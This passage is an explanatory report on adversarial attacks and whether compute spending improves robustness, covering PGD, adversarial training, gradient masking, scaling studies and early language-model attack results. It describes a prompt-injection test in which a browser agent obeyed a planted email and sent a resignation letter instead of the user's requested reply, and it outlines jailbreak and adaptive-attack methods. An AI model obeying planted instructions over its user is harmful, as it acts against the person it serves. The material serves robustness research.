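# Does more computing power make centralised machine learning systems harder to attack?

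## What is an adversarial attack, and where can a defender spend computing power?

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine learning system give a wrong or forbidden output by feeding it an input designed for that purpose, called an adversarial input. A machine learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Two kinds are image classifiers, which label pictures, and language models, which produce text and can also operate other software. Both can do well on ordinary inputs and still fail badly on adversarial ones.

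*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks and terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces adversarial attacks to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce adversarial inputs for neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI.

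The best-known adversarial input is an altered photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to the original photograph. The pattern changed each value in the picture by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the two pictures look the same to a human eye. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%. The attacker in this case succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label.

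Attacks on language models look quite different. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, to turn the model against its user's intent and exploit all the access it has. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one against the company's own web browser, in which a language model can read pages and messages and act on the user's behalf. An automated attacker that OpenAI had built to look for weaknesses planted an email in a test user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the model came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply.

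In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and works against the intent of the model's designer, usually to obtain harmful content. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a prompt injection, in which an outsider attacks the user.

### Goal, access and budget

A claim that a system resists attack means little unless it specifies which attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this specification a threat model and divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

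An untargeted attack, such as the panda, succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular label the attacker wants. For example, someone who writes a malicious program wants a malware detector to label it harmless. The NIST catalogue also separates attacks on a finished model, such as the panda and the resignation letter, from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself before the model is finished.

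What an attacker knows depends mostly on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has full access, including to the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, though a system that returns a confidence score for every possible answer reveals more than one that returns only the answer. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the model's design but not its weights. An attacker without access to the weights can also develop an attack on a different model and try it on the target, which is called a transfer attack.

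Most research tests defences against white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model, although few real attackers have that much access to a commercial system. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that full access permits the strongest attacks and therefore the most accurate measurement. Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography, also supports white-box testing. Under this principle, the defender should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and should rely only on small secrets, such as a key. Carlini and colleagues add that the defender must be able to replace such a secret easily if it leaks, and that an attacker must not be able to extract it by sending queries. Random numbers generated anew for each input meet both conditions.

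A perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits what the attacker can do. For images, it is usually a limit on how far the picture may change, and a common value is 8/255. Each pixel has a brightness value from 0 to 255 for each colour, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8 in either direction, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The limit is meant to keep the correct label the same. Without it, the attacker could replace the picture with a photograph of a gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the correct label.

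Carlini and colleagues concede that the per-pixel limit poorly matches real threats, because a real attacker has no reason to respect it. They defend it as a minimum test, arguing that a model that fails under this narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Text has no equally natural measure of distance. In practice, a prompt injection is limited by other things, such as which documents the attacker can write to.

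Two numbers summarise the outcome. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when each is attacked within the perturbation budget. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The two do not always add up to 100%. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly, and an attacker who tries those 90 succeeds on 30. Robust accuracy is 60%, because the ten pictures the model already got wrong count against it, while the attack success rate is 33%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, warns that success rates cannot be compared across threat models, because the success rate of an attack that only degrades performance measures a different risk from that of an attack that forces a chosen action.

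### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack on an image classifier uses the same method as training. To train a network, a computer runs an example through it (the forward pass) and computes the loss, a number that is large when the answer is wrong. It then works backwards through the layers (the backward pass) to compute the gradient, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. Training uses this gradient to adjust the weights and reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead, and changes the pixels slightly to increase the loss.

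Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the repeated form of this procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual yardstick. It runs as follows:

1. Start from the original picture plus a small random change within the budget.
2. Run the forward pass and compute the loss for the correct label.
3. Run the backward pass to find, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
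4. Move every pixel value by a fixed small step in the direction that increases the loss.
5. Pull back any value that has strayed outside the budget (this is the projection).
6. Repeat from step 2, ten times or a thousand, and keep the final picture.

In symbols, with $x_t$ for the picture after $t$ steps, $y$ for the correct label, $f_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, $L$ for the loss and $\alpha$ for the step size:

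$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t), y))\big)$$

With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, the random start might move the pixel value in the earlier example from 120 to 115. If the loss keeps rising with brightness, the value then climbs to 117, 119 and so on. The seventh step would bring it to 129, but the projection returns it to 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign.

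The panda picture was made with a cruder, one-step version that moves every value by the full budget at once. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such a small change can be enough because its effects add up across the input values. If a model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and sums the results, an attacker who shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values, so with an ε of 0.007 the sum moves by roughly a thousand times the average weight, though no single value has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size does little harm because the increases and decreases it causes in the sum tend to cancel. Real networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like sums for the same method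 to work.

PGD may not find the worst picture within the budget. When Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The experiment cannot rule out rare and much worse pictures that gradients do not lead to, and it covered ordinary networks, not ones built to hinder the search.

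Results from PGD also depend on settings such as the number and size of steps, and careless choices can make the test weak. For this reason, most studies of image classifiers now report accuracy under AutoAttack. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes AutoAttack as an ensemble of four attacks, some white-box and some black-box, with no settings to tune.

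This method is harder to apply to language models, because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Attackers therefore search through possible texts, either with a program or by hand.

### Adversarial training and its price

If a program can generate adversarial inputs at will, a trainer can put them to use. Adversarial training means attacking the model during training and teaching it the right answer on the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective in the form that most later work has adopted:

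$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner "max" represents the attacker, who looks for the change $\delta$ to a picture $x$ with label $y$ that makes the loss as large as possible, without changing any pixel by more than ε. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst-case loss over all pictures. The outer "min" represents the trainer, who chooses weights that make the average as small as possible. If the trainer could drive the worst-case loss close to zero, no permitted change would fool the model on those pictures. In practice nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly, so trainers approximate the solution by running a few steps of PGD.

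The extra computation comes from the inner problem, because the attack has to run again at every training step against the current model. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculated how much computation a typical set-up with ten attack steps needs. They counted FLOPs, which are floating-point operations such as additions or multiplications, and used the number in one forward pass as their unit. An ordinary training step takes about 3 units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass.

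An adversarial training step takes 27 units of computation, where one unit is a forward pass. Each of the ten attack steps takes a forward pass and a backward pass. The backward pass takes one unit instead of two because the attacker needs the gradient only for the picture and not for the weights, so the ten steps take 20 units. The set-up uses a training loss called TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean pictures against stability under attack. Attacking this loss takes one more forward pass on the clean picture, which brings the total to 21. Computing the loss takes two further forward passes, one on the clean picture and one on the attacked one, and the last backward pass runs through both and takes 4 units. The full 27 units are nine times the 3 units of an ordinary training step.

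Most of that factor depends on the number of attack steps. By the same count, the plain min-max objective without TRADES would take 23 units, a little under eight times as much as ordinary training, and TRADES with a single attack step would take 9, or three times as much. Using a single step is risky because if the attack used in training fails to find adversarial inputs reliably, the model does not learn to withstand a better one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) lists this failure among the recurring faults of published defences.

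### Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

A defence can make an attack fail without making the model much safer. PGD follows the gradient, and a defence can make the gradient useless while leaving the adversarial inputs in place, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value to the nearest ten before classification. A tiny change to a pixel then almost always leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Pictures that fool the classifier still exist within the budget, and an attacker can find them another way.

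*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how gradient masking arises and how an attacker can get past it. For a step like rounding, the attacker runs the defence as it is on the forward pass, but on the backward pass treats the step as if it left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but usually good enough. Defences that run a long chain of computations can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large. The attacker can often avoid this by restating the problem in other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain.

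Random defences need a different remedy. A provider might resize each picture by a random amount before classifying it, so that the gradient from any one run reflects one particular resizing and misleads the attacker about the next. The standard answer, Expectation over Transformation, is to average the gradient over many runs:

$$g = \frac{\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x, r_1), y) + \dots + \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x, r_n), y)}{n}$$

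Here $r_1$ to $r_n$ are $n$ separate draws of the random choice, and $g$ is the averaged gradient that the attacker follows. Averaging smooths out the quirks of single draws and leaves a direction that works against the defence overall. The attacker only needs to know how the defender draws the random numbers, and does not have to predict them. Each attack step now takes $n$ times as much computation.

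All of these are adaptive attacks, meaning they are designed with knowledge of the particular defence they face. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no program can produce them automatically, since each defence needs its own analysis. A defence that scores well under AutoAttack therefore needs further testing, especially if it uses randomness or extra computation when answering. Athalye and colleagues list some warning signs that a good score comes from masking. Black-box attacks may beat white-box ones, which should never happen when the white-box attacker has strictly more information. Random guessing may find adversarial inputs that PGD missed. An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation may still fail on some inputs, when it should succeed on all of them.

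A defender has to show that no attack succeeds, so researchers judge a defence by the strongest attack that anyone has found against it. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, yet an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly. Measured robust accuracy can also be too high, because some fragile pictures are counted as correct when an attack misses the worst change to them. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that every measured value is therefore an upper bound on the true one.

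The convention extends to the attacker's computing power, which matters when the defence also consists of computing power. Athalye and colleagues hold that a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues apply the same standard to language models. They accept defences that rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but not a defence that a cluster of ordinary chips can break in a day. A provider with a budget to protect may disagree, since a more expensive attack may attract fewer attackers, but that is an economic claim and needs its own evidence.

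### Where the computing power can go

A centralised system is a model that a provider runs on its own servers and that users reach over a network. The alternatives are a model that runs on the user's own phone or camera, and one that several independent parties run or train together, as in federated learning, where many participants each compute updates to a shared model. Centralisation matters here mainly because a data centre can run computations that a phone cannot. It also has advantages and risks unrelated to computing power, such as a view of all the traffic and a single point of failure.

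Those computations take place either in training or at inference. Training compute is the arithmetic used to build a model, and the provider pays for it once per model. Inference compute is the arithmetic used to produce each answer, so the provider pays for it again with every query.

| Way of spending | What it involves | Training compute (once) | Inference compute (per query) |
|---|---|---|---|
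| Larger model | More weights, usually with more training data | Higher | Higher |
| Adversarial training | Attacking the model at each training step | Several times higher | Unchanged |
| Ensemble | Several models answer and the system combines their outputs | Higher for each added model | Higher for each added model |
| Input cleaning | A further process alters the input to remove the attack | Sometimes a separate cleaning model | Higher, often with many repeated steps |
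| Reasoning or search | The model works through more steps or possibilities before it answers | May need training of its own | Higher, and adjustable |
| Guard classifier | A separate model screens the inputs or outputs of the main one | One more model, often a small one | One or more extra checks |

When a model runs on a user's own device, the extra computing for each query uses the device's battery and processor. In a centralised system, the provider does that computing and can pass the expense on through prices, though users still wait longer when the extra work delays the answer.

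Combining the listed defences multiplies the computation they need. Doubling the size of a network roughly doubles the computation in a forward pass, and so also in adversarial training at 27 passes per step. An ensemble of five such models needs five times as much, both in training and at every query. Adversarial training is the only listed defence that adds no computation per query, so a provider with heavy traffic can spread the extra training computation over a very large number of answers. Cleaning, extra reasoning and screening add computation to harmless queries too, unless the provider can tell in advance which inputs are hostile.

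## How much robustness does extra training compute buy in image classifiers?

Extra training compute can go into a larger network, more training pictures or more attack steps during adversarial training. Most of what researchers know about how much robustness this adds comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. Researchers train on 50,000 of the pictures and test on the other 10,000, and the usual perturbation budget is 8/255.

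RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences on this test by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under another attack if one has lowered it further. An ordinary network on the list labels 94.8% of clean test pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.0% under attack, and the current leader, from 2024, reaches 73.7%. The leading networks grew over those years, but training data and methods also improved, so the leaderboard alone cannot show how much of the gain came from compute.

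### A theoretical case for larger networks

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs far more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than to fit the data at all. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the model's output to the change in the input that produced it. If the constant is small, a small change to a picture cannot change the output much.

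Suppose there are $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each, and their labels contain some random noise. A model $f$ with $p$ parameters fits the examples more closely than the noise should allow, which means that it has partly memorised them. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem gives a minimum for its Lipschitz constant:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A model needs about $n$ parameters to fit $n$ examples, but about $n \times d$ to also keep its Lipschitz constant near 1, where $d$ is the dimension of the input. This is because the lower bound on the constant scales as $\sqrt{nd/p}$ for a model with $p$ parameters.

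Each CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and there are 50,000 training pictures, so $n \times d$ is about 154 million. A network with 50,000 parameters could in principle fit every label, but its Lipschitz constant would be at least about 55, the square root of 3,072. With 36 million parameters, the size of the widely used WideResNet-28-10, the minimum falls to about 2.

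The proof counts functions. In a space with many dimensions, a smooth function chosen before seeing the labels gives nearly the same output for nearly all inputs, provided the data have a property called isoperimetry, which Bubeck and Sellke assume. The function is then unlikely to match labels that vary at random, and its chance of matching all $n$ of them is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, where $L$ is its Lipschitz constant. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so probably none of them fits unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Rearranging that condition gives the formula. The result depends heavily on isoperimetry, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that this property improves on a standard probability bound only for functions whose Lipschitz constant is below roughly the square root of $d$.

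The theorem rules out small robust models but does not guarantee that a large model is robust. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) shows, for two simplified kinds of network, that models of the same size can differ in robustness because of their design. In a random-features model, the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and training sets only the last layer. For a broad class of these models, sensitivity to small changes in the input grows with the number of training examples, however many parameters the model has. The neural tangent kernel model approximates a network whose weights move little during training. With a suitable symmetric activation function, it becomes robust as soon as the number of parameters passes the minimum the theorem requires.

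Bubeck and Sellke call their own attempt to apply the theorem to real pictures highly speculative. The theorem limits the total size of a change, while most attacks limit the change to each pixel. It also concerns the fit to training data rather than accuracy on new pictures. The right value of $d$ is uncertain because real pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Bubeck and Sellke assumed between 15 and 150 effective dimensions, which gives a prediction of 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The prediction is too high but closer than the classical rule of one parameter per example. The same reasoning for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, gave 10 to 100 billion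 parameters, far more than any robustly trained network had by 2021.

### The return measured on 320 models

Debenedetti and colleagues measured the return directly by training 320 models on CIFAR-10, which took more than ten thousand GPU-hours. They varied the size of the network from 36 to 266 million weights, the number of attack steps from one to ten, the training loss, the length of training and whether the data included a million computer-generated pictures. They then sorted the models into 19 bands of training compute, took the most robust model in each band and fitted a curve through these:

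$$\text{robust accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

The constant 50.86 depends on the unit for counting FLOPs, so the exponent is the meaningful number. Ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.023. A model at 60% would rise to 61.4%, and reaching 70% would take about five million times the original compute.

The exponent is so small that rounding it to two decimal places matters a great deal. A true value of 0.015 would cut the five million figure to about 29,000, and a true value of 0.005 would raise it to more than 20 trillion. The models also cover only a hundredfold range of compute, and the curve explains about three quarters of the variation in the best accuracies. The study is good evidence that the slope is shallow, but it is not precise enough to estimate how much compute a given gain in robustness would need. Electricity use, unlike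 robustness, rose almost in step with compute.

The slope seems to reflect this set of training recipes as well as a general limit. Debenedetti and colleagues copied a published set-up with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58% but got only 59.92%, despite checking their code and settings carefully. Their best model reached 60.14%, well below the 71% already on the leaderboard. They also found that extra compute helped models much more when the training data included generated pictures, and none of their models had more than a million of these.

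### A formula with a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues treated data as a quantity to scale alongside the network. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test pictures:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B'}{D^{0.23}} + E'$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, while $E'$ is a floor that neither can lower. Both $B'$ and $E'$ depend on how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured by a standard score called FID, where 0 is perfect. The floor is

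$$E' = 0.48 \times (1 + \mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

and their best picture generator had an FID of 1.65. A straight line fitted to the same models converts loss into accuracy: robust accuracy is about 1.26 − 0.75 × $L$. This is accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which comes out about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

They used the formula to train the network that now leads RobustBench with 73.71%. It has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million pictures. With these numbers, the formula's size term is about 0.06, its data term about 0.08 and its floor about 0.56. The total loss of just under 0.70 corresponds to an accuracy of 73% to 74%, which fits the network's actual result well. The floor makes up four fifths of this loss, so even an infinitely large network trained on infinitely many pictures of the same quality would reach only about 84%. Perfect generated pictures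 would lower the floor to 0.48 and raise the limit to about 90%.

Progress towards that limit is slow. If the record network's training compute grew tenfold, split evenly between size and data, the formula predicts a gain of about 2.4 percentage points, and about 1.8 more from the next tenfold increase. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ FLOPs even with unlimited data, or 25,000 H100 chips running for about 3,000 years. The record network took about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, by their rule of 7,822 FLOPs per weight and picture. The estimate therefore extends the curve by a factor of about 700 million, and a small error in an exponent would shift it by orders of magnitude.

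The formula was more useful for deciding how to use a fixed amount of training compute. The previous record network, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it had been trained on. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million weights on more images and reached 71.59%, up from 70.69%. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the computation per query. They calculate that using a network half the best size for training adds only about 10% to the training compute, which is worthwhile for a provider that answers many queries.

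The 79-million-parameter network has about half the 154 million parameters that the law of robustness suggests for CIFAR-10. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies only to models that fit their training data below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the theorem's conclusion can be avoided by stopping training at that level. A network that sees each of many millions of pictures only a few times has little chance to memorise them.

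### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

Part of the gap to 100% may come from the test. The budget of 8/255 should keep the correct label the same, but an attack on a robust network has to change what the picture appears to show. Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack fooled their record network. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions.

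The people labelled about 64% of these pictures correctly on average, some 25% less than before the attack. If they would also have labelled the other 7,371 test pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. For 39% of them, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, for instance "dog" for a picture that was originally of a horse. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

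About 7 of the network's 26 percentage points of error therefore come from flaws in the test, and the other 19 are mistakes that people mostly avoid. There were very few labellers, and they all came from inside the project. The comparison also favours people in one respect, because the attack was designed to fool the network rather than the labellers.

### Comparing the two studies

The two fitted curves give similar near-term predictions. From the record accuracy, ten times the compute would add 1.7 percentage points according to the exponent from Debenedetti and colleagues, and 2.4 points according to the formula from Bartoldson and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, with the methods of 2023 and 2024, each further point required a large increase in compute.

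The two studies offer different evidence about a limit. The power law that Debenedetti and colleagues fitted would eventually pass 100%, so it cannot show where progress ends. Bartoldson and colleagues included a floor in their formula before fitting it, as studies of language models commonly do. The data determined the floor's height, but the 90% figure also depends on extending the curve to perfect generated pictures, which nobody has. The human test gives some support because its result is similar, but with only three people it could easily have been a few points higher or lower.

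Both studies used one collection of small pictures, one family of networks (WideResNets) and one per-pixel budget, so another kind of network might do better for the same compute. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, tested a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate. Earlier attempts to make vision transformers robust on CIFAR-10 had fallen short of WideResNets. Trained on 50 million generated pictures, this one reached 71.31% with about a third of the weights of the largest common WideResNet and little more than half the computation per picture.

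They then scaled up the new design. Using a larger transformer added 0.9 percentage points, and training the smaller one three times as long added 1.2. The larger one, trained five times as long, reached 74.97%, above the RobustBench record. Judging by their training speeds, this run took about 16 times the compute of the first and gained 3.7 points, or about 3 points for each tenfold increase. The new design started ahead of the old one but improved with compute almost as slowly.

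### How much of the gain came from data

Generated pictures come from a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into pictures resembling its training examples. In most of this work, the diffusion model was itself trained on the CIFAR-10 training set. Adversarial training needs far more data than ordinary training, because networks memorise the attacked versions of a small set and then fail on new pictures. Generating pictures takes little compute compared with adversarial training, and different training runs can reuse the same pictures.

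The RobustBench entries for two sizes of WideResNet give a rough idea of what data and size each contributed:

| Extra training pictures | Year | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | – | 57.1% |
| Real pictures from outside CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 63.4% | 66.1% |
| 20 million (smaller) or 50 million (larger), from a better generator | 2023 | 67.3% | 70.7% |

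The larger network does about seven times as much computation per picture as the smaller one and scores about 3 percentage points higher in each row. The same large network gained more than 13 points between the first row and the last, but training methods also changed over those years, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to data. Size also made little difference without extra data. In 2020, a WideResNet-34-20 trained only on the original pictures reached 56.8%, almost as much as the much deeper WideResNet-70-16.

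An experiment by Wu and colleagues separates the effect of data from that of compute more cleanly. They trained the same transformer for the same number of steps and changed only the share of generated pictures in the training data. With only the original 50,000 pictures, robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9%. It rose to 71.3% when half the pictures were generated and 73.8% when nine tenths were, then fell slightly to 73.6% when all were. The 17-point gain required no additional training compute, apart from the work of generating the pictures.

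### Adversarial training at web scale

ImageNet is a harder test than CIFAR-10, with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes at a much higher resolution. Researchers usually limit the attacker to perturbations of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit, so accuracies on the two tests are not comparable. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a framework called AdvXL to train a vision transformer with one billion weights on about 1.3 billion web images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.0%, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier model.

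The result depended on a training method that needs less compute. For most of the run, the network was trained on shrunken pictures against a weak attack of one or two steps. A short final phase used full-size pictures and three attack steps. In a trial on a smaller network, shrinking the pictures to half their width and height cut the computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by 2 percentage points. Using one attack step instead of three in the first phase halved the computation without lowering robust accuracy. Without the final phase, robust accuracy fell from 52.5% to 39.3%. The largest model took about 12 times the compute of the previous best. Wang and colleagues estimate that ordinary adversarial training on the same data would have taken about 250 times as much.

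Web pictures have captions instead of labels, so the network learned to match each attacked picture to its caption. A separate language network, which stayed fixed during training, turned the captions into numbers for the comparison.

Their scaling runs show when extra compute pays. Accuracy here is under a 20-step PGD attack, and the smallest run counts as one unit of compute:

| Network | Pictures beyond ImageNet's 1.3 million | Training compute | Robust accuracy |
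|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 1 | 52.5% |
| Medium | None | 3 | 54.7% |
| Large | None | 11 | 54.9% |
| Medium | About 13 million | 3 | 56.1% |
| Medium, trained longer | About 13 million | 7 | 58.3% |
| Large, trained longer | About 13 million | 16 | 60.5% |
| Medium, trained longer | 400 million | 18 | 62.2% |
| Large, trained longer | About 1.3 billion | 77 | 68.2% |

On the original photographs, a larger network used 11 times the compute and gained only 2.4 percentage points, similar to the returns on CIFAR-10. Training the medium network on more varied pictures gained 1.4 points with no extra compute. Scaling up the network, data and training time together increased compute 77-fold and gained almost 16 points, or about 8 for each tenfold increase, with no sign of levelling off. The slow returns on CIFAR-10 therefore do not hold generally. They may partly reflect how little real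 data CIFAR-10 provides, since a diffusion model trained on 50,000 pictures cannot supply the variety of a billion photographs.

The additional scale also helped against types of attack not used in training. The network was trained only against attacks with the per-pixel limit, but its accuracy was 70.4% when the limit applied to the overall (Euclidean) size of the change and 46.7% when it applied to the sum of all pixel changes. The best earlier models trained in the same way reached 56.2% and 33.8%.

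Bubeck and Sellke's estimate that a robust ImageNet model needs at least 10 billion parameters remains untested, because the largest AdvXL network has 1 billion. That network labels only 71% of attacked photographs correctly.

Scaling up ordinary training can also help against cruder attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models trained without adversarial inputs, using several attacks, including one based on geometric masks. Among four sizes of the DINOv2 model, all trained on 142 million pictures, the mask attack succeeded 39.7% of the time against the smallest and 8.1% against the largest. Attacks that follow the gradient are much harder to resist, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench fails on every picture when attacked this way.

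### Records since 2024

RobustBench had no new CIFAR-10 record by the middle of 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), from June, still lists the network of Bartoldson and colleagues in first place. *VanillaBench* (2026), from July, counts 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255, the newest of them from 2024. The pause does not show that 73.7% is near a limit, because researchers may have moved on to other problems. Wu and colleagues' 74.97% is higher but is not on the leaderboard.

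MeanSparse (2024) was the only entry that seemed to beat the record through method alone, but its gain disappeared under an adaptive attack. It takes a finished network and suppresses small variations in its intermediate values, which requires hardly any compute. Added to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that replaced the added step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass cut this to 73.10%, less than the network had scored without the addition. The score of a second CIFAR-10 network fell from 72.08% to 68.94% in the same way. RobustBench records a similar fall on CIFAR-100, a version of the test with 100 classes, from 44.78% to 42.25%. In all three cases, the added step made the network slightly easier to fool and also made its robustness harder to measure.

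On ImageNet, the gains after AdvXL have been small. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, from 2025, reports 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, half a percentage point more than AdvXL. It combined generated images and larger networks with a fix for an instability where the loss swings up and down and the network starts to overfit. Scale and method both contributed, as they did in Wu and colleagues' transformer.

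## Are larger language models harder to attack?

Larger image classifiers resist attack better, mainly when they train on attacked pictures and have enough varied data. Larger language models similarly gain more from each example when they train on attacks, but size alone gives little reliable protection. Size here means the number of parameters (weights). Most of a large model's training compute usually goes into pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from general text.

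The most systematic evidence comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), which tested the same attacks on models that differ more than a thousandfold in size.

### The models, tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues used two families of openly available models. The ten Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so they differ mainly in size. The researchers replaced each model's output layer with one that chooses between two labels, leaving models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The second family, Qwen2.5, is newer and was trained on far more text, and they used its models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned (further trained) the models on 20,000 examples of each classification task.

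| Task | What the model decides | Accuracy before attack, smallest Pythia | Accuracy before attack, largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |
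| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |

A seventh task, StrongREJECT, tests text generation by sending harmful requests to the chat versions of Qwen2.5. An attack succeeds if another language model judges that the target model answered the request. In all seven tasks, Howe and colleagues counted only the inputs that a model had handled correctly before the attack, so that a small model's ordinary mistakes would not look like a lack of robustness.

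All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the input. The simplest tries random tokens until a string fools the model. The strongest, GCG, is a white-box attack that uses the model's gradients to choose better tokens step by step. The third, BEAST, builds its string one token at a time without gradients. The added string does not change the correct answer, since a spam email followed by a few odd words is still spam.

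### Size without safety training

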